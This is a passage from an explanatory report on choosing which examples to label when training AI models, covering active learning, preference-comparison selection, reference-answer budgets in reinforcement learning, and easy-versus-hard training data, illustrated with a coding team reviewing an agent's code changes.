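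This exponential saving depends on conditions that rarely hold in real labelling. The first is that the labels are correct. If each review has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35% of the time, and a single mistake permanently sends the search into the wrong half. Taking a majority vote of seven independent reviews at each step raises the chance of success to 97%. This takes 70 reviews, still far fewer than random labelling needs.

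Labeling errors do more damage when they become more common near the cut-off, and borderline cases tend to be the hardest to judge. If reviewers are right 60% of the time on a change, it takes about 65 votes for a 95% chance that the majority is right, compared with about 6,800 if they are right 51% of the time. With error-free labels, one more label halves the error in locating the cut-off. When accuracy falls steadily to 50% at the cut-off, halving that error takes about four times as many labels.

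The search also fails if the model has the wrong form. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.7, but changes that score between 0.20 and 0.25 are insecure too, because the tool misreads one programming framework. The first change reviewed, at 0.5, is secure, so the team reviews only higher-scoring changes after that. It finds the cut-off precisely, but its model wrongly passes 5% of all changes. A random sample of 100 would have included about five of them.

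A poor starting model causes a similar problem. In practice, the model has to use its first few labels to learn which line to search along. If none of those labeled examples contains a race condition, the model may confidently rate changes with race conditions as secure. An algorithm that picks low-confidence examples will then keep skipping those changes.

### How the selection rules work

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples whose labels the model finds hardest to predict. A common measure is entropy,

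H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the model's probability for label *i*. With two possible labels, H is 1 when the model gives each a 50% chance and 0 when it is certain.

A second rule picks examples on which a committee of models disagrees. Each model is trained on a different part of the labelled data. One way to measure disagreement is to subtract the average entropy of the models' individual predictions from the entropy of their average prediction.

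Suppose the programmers can label two of five changes, and three models have estimated the probability that each is insecure.

| Change | Three estimates | Average | Entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: payment code | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B: login code | 10%, 40%, 85% | 45% | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| C: login code | 10%, 35%, 75% | 40% | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| D: database migration | 5%, 20%, 50% | 25% | 0.81 | 0.14 |
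| E: documentation | 1%, 2%, 3% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Uncertainty sampling picks A and B. The committee rule picks B and C, leaving out A because all three models give it the same estimate, which suggests that the change is ambiguous and a label would improve them little. But B and C are both login code, so labeling one may make a label for the other unnecessary. A diversity rule groups similar examples and takes at most one from each group, so combining it with the committee rule gives B and D.

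The fourth approach, experimental design, calculates how much each possible label would improve the model's estimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this for a model that learns from choices between two answers. If the answers differ by x on a single feature and the model gives the first a probability p of winning, the label contributes p(1 − p)x² units of information. A 50–50 comparison with a difference of 1 gives 0.25 units. A 90–10 comparison with a difference of 2 gives 0.36, so the more predictable comparison can be the better one to label.

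With several features, the information from each label is a matrix. A popular version, D-optimal design, adds up the matrices and picks the set of labels whose total has the largest determinant. Suppose there are two features. If two labels each give 0.25 units of information about the first feature and none about the second, the determinant of their total is 0.5 × 0 = 0. With one label about each feature, it is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. So the rule favours variety without a separate grouping step.

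Liu and colleagues also describe methods that choose who labels each comparison. In their model, each annotator has a consistency parameter, β, and the information from a label grows with β² when the two answers are close. On such comparisons, a label from an annotator with twice the β gives about four times as much information.

Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that D-optimal design uses labels on comparisons whose winner is already clear. Suppose the estimated differences in quality for three comparisons are 2.0 ± 1.5, 0.2 ± 0.6 and 0.1 ± 0.3. A rule based only on the width of the interval picks the first, even though its interval is entirely above zero. Uncertainty sampling picks the third, whose estimate is closest to zero. Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the size of the estimate from the margin of error and picks the comparison with the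 largest result, which is the second (0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4).

They proved that the difference can be large. Suppose there are d unrelated comparisons, all easy except for one near-tie with a true difference of ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a standard design rule needs about d/ε² labels to find every winner, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and an ε of 0.1, the standard rule needs about 10,000 labels and theirs needs about 200. Both rules need about 1/ε² labels for the near-tie, but theirs stops labeling the other 99 comparisons once the winners are clear.

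On Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, Zhao and Jun's rule for choosing examples produced more accurate reward models than random selection or four other rules. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up. Zhao and Jun's rule also did best when the reward models were used to pick the best of eight answers to new prompts, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. Each reward model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, and Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model would improve an assistant trained with it.

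### What selection does to the training set

Chosen examples are a biased sample. Suppose 2% of the agent's changes are insecure, but 40% of the labelled ones are, because the selection rule favours suspicious changes. A model trained on that set will overestimate the risk of ordinary changes. If selection depended only on whether a change was insecure, a prediction of 50% would correspond to a true probability of about 3%.

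The standard correction weights each example by one divided by its chance of selection, so a change with a 1% chance counts 100 times. A few heavily weighted labels can then dominate the result. Weighting cannot correct the bias if the rule always takes the highest-scoring examples, because the rest had no chance of selection. The bias may not matter if the team only needs to rank changes by risk. If the team also needs accurate probabilities, a small random sample is often enough to recalibrate them.

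Zhao and Jun's proof relies on a confidence interval that holds only if the choice of comparisons didn't depend on earlier answers. The version of their algorithm with a general guarantee therefore finishes by collecting fresh labels for every comparison it chose in its main rounds, which doubles the number of labels needed for those rounds.

Selecting examples can also increase the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5% of changes are so ambiguous that reviewers' labels are no better than coin tosses, and the model is equally unsure about another 5% that it could learn from. Uncertainty sampling then spends half its labels on ambiguous changes, compared with 5% for random sampling. Reviewers also make more mistakes on borderline changes that do have a right answer. If 30% of labels are wrong on chosen examples and 10% on random ones, the effective-sample-size formula implies that a chosen example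 must be four times as informative as a random one to break even.

This tendency is useful when an algorithm picks old labels to recheck because they differ from the model's predictions. When the team is choosing new training examples, it is a reason to prefer committee disagreement to plain uncertainty.

### When useful examples are rare

If a fraction r of the pool is useful and a fraction q of the selected examples is useful, selection finds q/r times as many useful examples per label as random sampling. When 1% of the pool is useful and selection raises that to 40%, the team needs a fortieth as many labels to find the same number of useful examples. When half the pool is useful, even perfect selection only halves the number of labels needed.

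*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) estimated that choosing which solutions to label was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling them at random. Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on labels for each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. Many wrong solutions were uninformative because they contained mistakes that a reward model could already spot. The team therefore used a small reward model to score 1,000 solutions per problem, and filled 80% of the training set with the most convincing solutions that reached a wrong final answer.

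That figure comes from comparing the slopes of two fitted lines. In that experiment, a larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people. The largest selected set performed slightly below its trend line. The method also needed an answer key to tell which solutions were wrong. Lightman and colleagues tried retraining the small model as labels came in, but this made the process unstable.

Google reported a much larger saving. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google's advertising team trains models to detect policy violations such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads. A language model first labels ads as clickbait or benign, and an algorithm groups similar ads within each class. Where a clickbait group overlaps a benign one, the algorithm finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and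 sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it favours those that cover more of the range of ads. The model then trains on part of the expert labels, and the process repeats.

Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels for each of two tasks. They measured agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

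| Task | Model size (parameters) | About 100,000 crowd labels | Selected expert labels | Number used for training | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | about 400 | 0.81 |
| Simpler | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | about 400 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | about 250 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | about 250 | 0.78 |

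The smaller model only matched its baseline, while the larger one improved by 55% to 65%. The experts also labelled evaluation examples, about 250 for the simpler task and 150 for the harder one. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger production models, for which the post gives no detailed results.

The study had no group of models trained on randomly chosen expert labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from selection and how much from better labels. The crowd's agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the harder one. If 40% of ads break the rules, as in the selected data, those figures imply error rates of roughly 20% and 28%. If the errors were random, 100,000 such labels could still be as useful as tens of thousands of clean ones, so random errors probably can't explain why a few hundred expert labels did as well or better. Crowd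 workers may have misunderstood the policy in consistent ways.

Selection must have contributed too. With a violation rate below 1%, 400 randomly chosen ads would include fewer than four violations, while the selected set had about 160. Experts would have needed to label more than 16,000 random ads to find that many. But a much simpler rule, such as labelling equal numbers of ads that the first model classified as clickbait and as benign, might have avoided much of that extra labelling.

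The test also favoured the models trained on selected labels. Krause and Chang evaluated every model on examples from the same selection process, so the test set contained far more violations and borderline cases than ordinary traffic. The selected training examples had a similar mixture, whereas only about 5% of the crowd-labelled ads were violations. The reported scores don't show how the models compare on a random sample of ads.

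### When every answer is already informative

Choosing which examples to label has a mixed record when people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated answers to each prompt with 30 models from 12 families, then used different rules to pick two answers for comparison. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting choices with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They also trained a reward model on the same data.

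The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points. The assistant's score is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's score comes from one.

| Rule for picking two answers | Answers judged per prompt | Assistant | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
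| Likely best and likely worst, with some randomness | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Actual best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Always one large and one small Qwen model | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues' two rules, which select for a large gap in quality, did well on both measures. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen this way produced better assistants than training on 60,000 random ones, which is the basis for the claim that the rules need one-sixth of the data. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen comparisons to match one trained on the full original dataset.

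In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes produced a worse assistant than choosing pairs at random. Zhao and Jun found near-ties the most informative, but their goal was a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, including pairs where a mistake would hardly matter. Melikidze and colleagues used DPO, which needs a good answer to imitate and a bad one to avoid, and two equally strong answers provide little contrast. Labels for near-ties are also noisier. Finally, Zhao and Jun's theory assumes a fixed list of pairs, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could form new pairs from 30 answers to each prompt.

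The method in the last row of the table produced the best assistant without using a judge, which weakens the case for paying for labels. It assumes that the larger of two Qwen models gave the better answer. However, its reward model was poor, and the assistant's lead disappeared with two other training methods, perhaps because the same two models wrote every pair. For ordinary tasks, a wide gap in quality between the two answers may matter more than who labels them.

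An AI judge also supplied all the labels in the other rows, so the experiment doesn't show how many human labels the method would save. The method saves only labels, because the researchers still had to generate answers with 30 models for every prompt.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found almost no benefit from selection in *online* DPO, where the model in training writes the answers. The study trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. One group of models learned from random pairs of answers. The other learned from pairs chosen by an algorithm, which first picked the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest gap in quality, as estimated by the model in training. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to three versions of GPT-5.

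With Qwen3-1.7B and Skywork, a stronger reward model, the trained models beat their starting point in about 50% to 60% of comparisons, with no significant difference between active and random selection. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, random selection consistently gave higher win rates, but active selection better preserved the models' scores on general benchmarks. Each round of selecting, labelling and training took about 20 times as long with active selection.

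Both studies favoured pairs with a large estimated gap in quality, so the pool of answers probably explains much of the difference in their results. Answers from 30 models of very different sizes vary greatly in quality, so a selection rule can find pairs with large gaps. One model's answers to the same prompt are more alike. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are already so relevant to its training that random pairs work well. The studies also estimated quality differently. Melikidze and colleagues used a separate reward model that improved with each batch of labels, while Oh and colleagues relied on the language model itself.

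Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When trained for harmlessness on randomly chosen pairs, it lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks with one judge and 12.4 with another. The standard deviations were 15.9 and 14.1, because only some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points, with standard deviations below 1. The gaps between random and active selection were much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

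The study tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. It included no programming or long reasoning tasks, and AI judges supplied every label. A rule based on diversity might have done better. Still, the finding that capable models gain little from selection fits Mallen and Belrose's result, where asking experts about the examples the model was least confident about raised accuracy by only two points. Google's larger model gained more from selection than its smaller one, which points the other way, but both models were small. These results don't show that a stronger base model always makes selection less useful.

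### Choosing which reference answers to buy

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, one way to save on reference answers is to reward whichever answer the model gives most often. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that this works for a while and then tends to collapse. Training reinforces the model's common mistakes, so its most frequent answers become less accurate, and rewarding those answers reinforces more mistakes. The researchers asked which problems should get a correct reference answer if the budget covers only 20% of them.

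They measure a label's value by how much it would change the training signal. Suppose five of eight attempts give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. Without a label, the five attempts at 12 count as right and each gets an advantage of +0.77, while the others get −1.29. If the true answer is 15, the two attempts at 15 should have received +1.73 and the rest −0.58. The distance between the two lists (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 5.3. If none of the eight attempts is right, every advantage should have been zero, and the distance is 2.8. If 12 is right, the distance is zero and the label adds nothing.

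Labels are therefore most valuable on problems where the most common answer is wrong but a few attempts are right. If no attempt is right, a label only removes a bad signal. Plain entropy can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on how the attempts are spread across answers.

Nobody can calculate the distance before buying the label, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to predict it. The first estimates whether the most common answer to a problem is right, and the method trains on the most reliable of these answers without buying labels for them. The second ranks the remaining problems by expected distance, and the team buys reference answers for those at the top and discards the rest. Each purchased answer also helps train the classifiers.

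The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems. The researchers already had all the reference answers and revealed only those that each method chose.

| Model | Before training | No reference answers | 20% chosen at random | 20% chosen by entropy | 20% chosen by the new method | All reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 22.5% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
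| Qwen3 4B | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 31.5% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 36.9% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

With a fifth of the labels, the new method for choosing examples achieved 85% to 95% of the gain from full labelling. Labelling randomly chosen examples did no better than using no labels. For the smallest model, 40% of the reference answers were enough to match full labelling.

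These comparisons overstate the benefit of choosing labels well, because the new method also discards problems it classifies as unreliable. The random and entropy methods kept every unlabeled problem and used its most common answer, and many of those answers were wrong. When Wang and colleagues removed those problems and trained only on the purchased answers, the simpler methods improved. Another of their comparisons also suggests that discarding problems helps. When they chose labels by the true distance, which requires knowing every answer in advance, but kept the other problems in training, the 4B model scored 35.0%. It scored 37.1% with the method that only estimated the distance but could discard unreliable problems.

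For the coding team, then, discarding doubtful free labels may matter as much as choosing which expert labels to buy. The team could start by comparing random selection of coding problems with a more elaborate method, leaving unreliable labels out of both groups.

### When selection pays for itself

Suppose a label costs c, selecting each example costs a further s, and a chosen label is worth g random ones. Selection is worthwhile when

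g > 1 + s/c

Lightman and colleagues estimated that labeling a chosen example is worth labeling 2.6 random ones. If so, the team can spend up to 1.6 times the price of a label on selecting each example and still do at least as well as choosing at random.

The same selection method can be wasteful with cheap AI labels but worthwhile with expensive expert ones. Suppose a round of training with 100 random labels costs $1 in computing time, and selection raises that cost about 20-fold, the increase Oh and colleagues measured. Selection then adds about 19 cents per label. If AI labels cost $0.001 each, a chosen label would have to be worth more than 190 random ones to justify the extra cost. With the programmers' quick reviews, at $15 each, a chosen label would only have to be worth about 1.3% more than a random one.

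Delays can use up more of the budget than computing does. If the programmers label one change at a time and wait for the model to retrain after each, they spend most of their time waiting. Zhao and Jun chose comparisons in batches of 50 for this reason, and Google's experts worked in five or six rounds. Diversity matters more in larger batches, because the most uncertain examples in a batch are often nearly identical.

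A team can also have a language model write new examples for people to label. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, covers both this option and selection from an existing pool. Generated examples could help with faults so rare that the pool contains hardly any, but they may differ from the faults the agent produces.

Choosing which examples to label would probably help the coding team most with its rarest changes. If 3% of changes touch login code, a search by file name finds them with almost no effort and makes each review about 33 times as likely to cover one as random sampling would. More elaborate selection methods should therefore be compared with that search rather than with random sampling. The team should still label some changes at random in every round, because the selection rule may never pick changes with a kind of fault that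 the model confidently mistakes for sound code.

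## Should experts label hard cases, easy cases or a wider range?

Selection algorithms usually favour hard cases, but "hard" has at least three meanings. A case can be hard for the model, which often gets it wrong. It can be hard for the labeller, who needs a long time or makes mistakes. Or it can be rare, so the training data contains few like it.

### Three kinds of hard case

Suppose the coding agent's changes include these three kinds.

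| Kind of change | Share of all changes | Agent gets it right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and time-zone code | 10% | 50% | 15 minutes |
| Large clean-ups across many files | 10% | 99% | 4 hours |
| Database migrations | 1% | 80% | 15 minutes |

The team should collect plenty of labels for the date code, because the agent has a lot to learn there and the changes are quick to review. A clean-up takes 16 times as long to review, and the agent would learn almost nothing from the label. Migrations are also quick to review, but a random sample of 100 changes contains only about one, so the team should spend its time finding them.

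Some cases are hard for both the model and the labeller. Labelling them is worthwhile only if the extra information outweighs the higher price and the extra mistakes. If hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones and have random errors 20% of the time instead of 10%, the effective-sample-size formula implies that a correctly labelled hard case must be as informative as 3.6 correctly labelled easy ones. If the error rates are 40% for hard cases and 20% for easy ones, it must be as informative as 18.

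Experts' impressions are a poor guide to what a model finds hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing, which assumes that

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

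These estimates correlated only weakly with human measures of difficulty such as school grade. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but −0.08 on the competition problems in MATH. The team should let its agent attempt the tasks to find out which ones are hard for it.

### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

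If a model trained on easy problems also does well on hard ones, experts can stick to problems they can label quickly and correctly. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it on questions ranging from third-grade science to college physics and computer science. They sorted the questions by six human measures of difficulty, such as grade level and expert rating, and one based on models' errors. They then put eight or ten easy or hard examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70B, tested it on hard questions, and calculated

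supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each term is the accuracy on hard questions after seeing easy examples, hard examples or none. Easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on all six human measures. They recovered less when the distance was very large. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples 57%.

Hase and colleagues also compared easy and hard labels under a fixed budget, using simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. When hard labels cost twice as much, easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

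The labels probably worked by drawing out knowledge the model already had. Hase and colleagues don't claim to have taught it new skills, and even their fine-tuning used only 160 examples.

Checking a hard solution may be easier to learn than producing one. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator to judge each step of a solution, using only problems from the three easiest levels of MATH. They then used it to reward a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from all five levels. The table shows the model's accuracy on 500 test problems.

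| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on solutions from levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on levels 1–3, rewards for final answers only | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on all levels, with the evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The last model beat the previous best result of 33.0% for reinforcement learning with supervision on every level. But nearly all of the improvement came from the easier levels. On levels 4 and 5, it solved about three more problems out of 262.

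The evaluator idea looks better on programming tasks. Sun and colleagues trained an evaluator on introductory problems and had it pick the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. This solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, up from 6.0% when the model wrote only one program. The coding team's reviews of small changes might therefore help train an AI reviewer for larger ones.

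Newer tests are less encouraging. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. When the test level was much harder or much easier than the training level, some models did worse than before training.

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated generalization because they used two or three broad groups sorted by human difficulty, so the "hard" group contained many questions that models find easy. That is plausible, but their training sets were small, since a tenth of the science benchmark ARC is 117 questions. Five passes through so few examples, whether easy or hard, may do little for a model that has already learned to follow instructions.

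*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) raises a different concern, that standard benchmarks leave out problems likely to arise when people can't judge the hard cases. The training data may be unbalanced, some tasks may be impossible, and the model may rely on a conspicuous feature unrelated to the truth.

### When hard examples teach more

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found that whether hard or easy examples are better depends on how much data a team starts with. In their theory, a simple linear classifier learns a boundary between two classes, and an example is hard if it lies close to that boundary. Training on the hardest examples gives a lower error than training on a random subset of the same size when data is plentiful, but the easiest examples are the better choice when data is scarce.

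Easy examples show roughly where the boundary between classes lies, and hard ones fix its exact position. A model trained only on hard examples before it has learned the basics will overfit to them. When Sorscher and colleagues trained an image classifier on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, easy examples were more useful when data was scarce and hard ones when it was plentiful.

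In this theory, the error with n random examples falls in proportion to 1/n. If the team instead keeps a shrinking fraction of a growing pool, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. As in the search for a cut-off, this assumes that every label is correct.

Most of the difficulty measures that Sorscher and colleagues reviewed need a label for every example before they can rank any, so they save computing power but not expert time. The researchers developed a measure that needs no labels and did about as well as the best of the others.

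A pretrained language model has already learned many of the basics, so hard examples might be useful even in a small dataset. The best evidence on this comes from reinforcement learning.

### Problem difficulty in reinforcement learning

Since group-based training learns only from a mixture of successes and failures, a problem's value depends on how often it produces one. If the model solves a problem with probability s and makes G attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

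1 − s^G − (1 − s)^G

With eight attempts, the chance that a problem gives a signal is 99% if the model solves it half the time, 57% at a 10% success rate, and 8% at a 1% success rate. The formula is symmetric, so a problem with a 90% success rate is as likely to give a signal as one with a 10% success rate. But as the model improves, the harder problem's success rate moves towards 50%, which makes it more useful, while the easier problem's rate moves towards 100%, where it stops giving a signal. A reference answer for the harder problem therefore stays useful for longer.

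Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, tested this with a budget that covered a tenth of the available problems. They had each model attempt every problem several times, then trained it on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth, a tenth from the middle or a random tenth. The table shows the improvement on GSM8K in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
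|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Consistent with this explanation, the hardest problems gave Qwen3-4B mixed results in 34% of training steps, compared with 19% for random problems and 4% for the easiest. Training on the hardest tenth also worked best on a task about tracking shuffled objects, although that tenth was only about a dozen problems.

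The title overstates the case, though. A team that doesn't measure difficulty would label a random sample, and on GSM8K random problems produced 86% to 98% of the gain that the hardest ones did. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the hardest problems improved Qwen3-4B's score on a much harder competition test, but the improvement was one more correct answer on a 15-question test. They also measured difficulty by checking attempts against the correct answers, which a team still deciding what to label doesn't have. That team would need a substitute, such as the classifiers that Wang, Lu and colleagues trained to predict which problems are worth labelling.

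Two studies got better results by leaving the hardest problems out of training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) grouped problems by how often Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters solved them in eight attempts. Training on medium problems gave the largest gains, and training on hard ones gave the smallest. Easy and medium problems together worked better than the full dataset. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on levels 1 to 3 of MATH solved 29.0% of level 4 problems, compared with 12.5% after training on all five levels.

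These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies define "hard" differently. Pikus and colleagues used the hardest tenth of a grade-school dataset, which still contains problems that a 4- or 14-billion-parameter model sometimes solves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* defines hard problems as those the model failed in all eight attempts. Its medium problems may be much like the hard ones in Pikus and colleagues' study.

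*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained a separate model on each of five difficulty levels and tested all five on an equal mix of levels. The models trained on the two hardest levels did best overall, and those trained on easier levels did not generalize to harder problems. This contradicts *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, unless the models' starting strength explains the difference. The best difficulty may also change during training. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) found that easier problems helped more early on and harder ones helped more once progress had levelled off.

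### Problems the model almost never solves

Very hard problems can make a model worse as well as waste money. If one of eight attempts succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 when half of them succeed, so training strongly reinforces an answer that may have been a lucky guess. In one case from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, the model answered a geometry question with "40" and no reasoning, and earned the full reward. When the researchers trained models on one problem at a time, some hard problems helped, but many left the model worse.

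Choosing the hardest problems also concentrates labelling mistakes. If 5% of reference answers are wrong and the model never matches them, those problems all look unsolvable. A team that picks the hardest 10% could then fill half of its training set with wrong answers. An expert should check a few of the reference answers before labelling more hard problems.

Other problems look unsolvable only because the model had too few attempts. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all of eight attempts 43% of the time. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined problems that an earlier study had called unlearnable. A small model did improve on them, at about a third of the rate for other difficult problems. Of 218 problems that had earned no reward in at least one training run, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts.

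Chakma and colleagues also measured how well two lists of hard problems agree when the measurement is repeated. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the overlap was 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 means identical lists. They estimate that an overlap of 0.90 would take about 242 attempts per problem. Erdil and colleagues' projection implies a price of $7.50 per attempt for large models, so measuring one problem's difficulty that precisely would cost about $1,800, close to the top price for the task itself.

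The measurement wouldn't stay accurate for long either. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano didn't solve every time and gave them to another model, gpt-oss-120b. Almost a third moved between the categories of never, sometimes and always solved. Raising the answer length limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked 1,495 problems, and the success rates for half of them changed by at least 12.5 points from the start to the end of training.

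A rough filter is therefore good enough. The team can drop problems the agent always solves, set aside those it never solves, and retry the latter after some training. The group set aside is often small. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model failed all 64 attempts on only about 7% of 2,000 competition problems.

### Cases the labels don't cover

Labeling more familiar cases doesn't reduce a model's errors on cases unlike any it has seen. Suppose 95% of code changes are of familiar kinds and 5% are database migrations. Suppose also that an AI reviewer trained on n labels from one group has an error rate of 1/√n on that group, and that those labels don't improve its accuracy on the other group. The reviewer guesses on a group it has never seen.

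| Labels for familiar changes | Labels for migrations | Error on familiar changes | Error on migrations | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 1.6% | 50% | 4.0% |
| 8,000 | 0 | 1.1% | 50% | 3.6% |
| 3,800 | 200 | 1.6% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| 3,500 | 500 | 1.7% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Without any migrations in the training set, the overall error can't fall below 2.5%, however many labels the team buys. Doubling the budget helps much less than moving 200 labels to migrations. The third row shows what a random sample of 4,000 would contain on average. It is close to the best split, so the big loss comes from leaving a group out entirely.

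The best split changes if some mistakes are more serious than others. If the error in each group falls as n^(−b), each group should get labels in proportion to

(share of cases × cost of a mistake)^(1/(1 + b))

Here b is 0.5, so the exponent is 2/3. If all mistakes do equal harm, migrations should get about 12% of the labels. If a mistake on a migration does ten times as much harm as other mistakes, migrations should get 39%.

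Labels for one group of cases often help the model with others, but how much they help depends on how the groups differ. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on simpler versions of planning tasks, and most training methods also improved their performance on more complex versions. When the same kind of procedure appeared in a different representation, the benefit was close to zero or negative. If the coding team wants to judge larger Python changes, labelling only small ones might be enough, but the team shouldn't assume that those labels will help with configuration files.

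Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested breadth directly in *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*. They trained a search model to find relevant passages in MS MARCO, a dataset with about 400,000 training queries from Bing. An AI model had marked an average of 6.5 relevant passages per query, and the researchers spread a fixed number of these labels over more or fewer queries. The ranking score is higher when the first relevant passage appears nearer the top of the results, and recall is the share of relevant passages that appear in the first 1,000 results.

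| Queries used | Relevant passages per query | Ranking score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 29.8 | 93.6% |
| 50% | 2 | 29.5 | 93.8% |
| 33% | 3 | 27.8 | 93.7% |
| 25% | 4 | 26.6 | 93.7% |
| 100% (four times as many labels) | 4 | 30.6 | 94.8% |

Covering more queries improved the ranking but made almost no difference to recall. The last two rows show the effect of quadrupling the number of labels. Going from a quarter of the queries to all of them, with four passages each, added 4.0 points, while going from one passage to four on every query added only 0.7.

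Part of that difference may reflect label quality, since the AI model listed the most useful passages first and the second to fourth labels were probably worse. Wang and colleagues also assume that every label costs the same. A person who has just read a query and its candidate passages may need only a few seconds to mark a second passage, so labeling two passages for half of the queries could cost less than labeling one for every query.

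None of these experiments involved safety training or human preferences, but the two-group argument should still apply to both. For example, a model whose safety labels all concern weapons may learn little about how to answer someone in a mental health crisis. Separate experiments would be needed to find out how many different prompts such training requires.

### Which choice suits which team

Data volume, model strength and label accuracy all affect the choice, and the evidence for some combinations is much better than for others.

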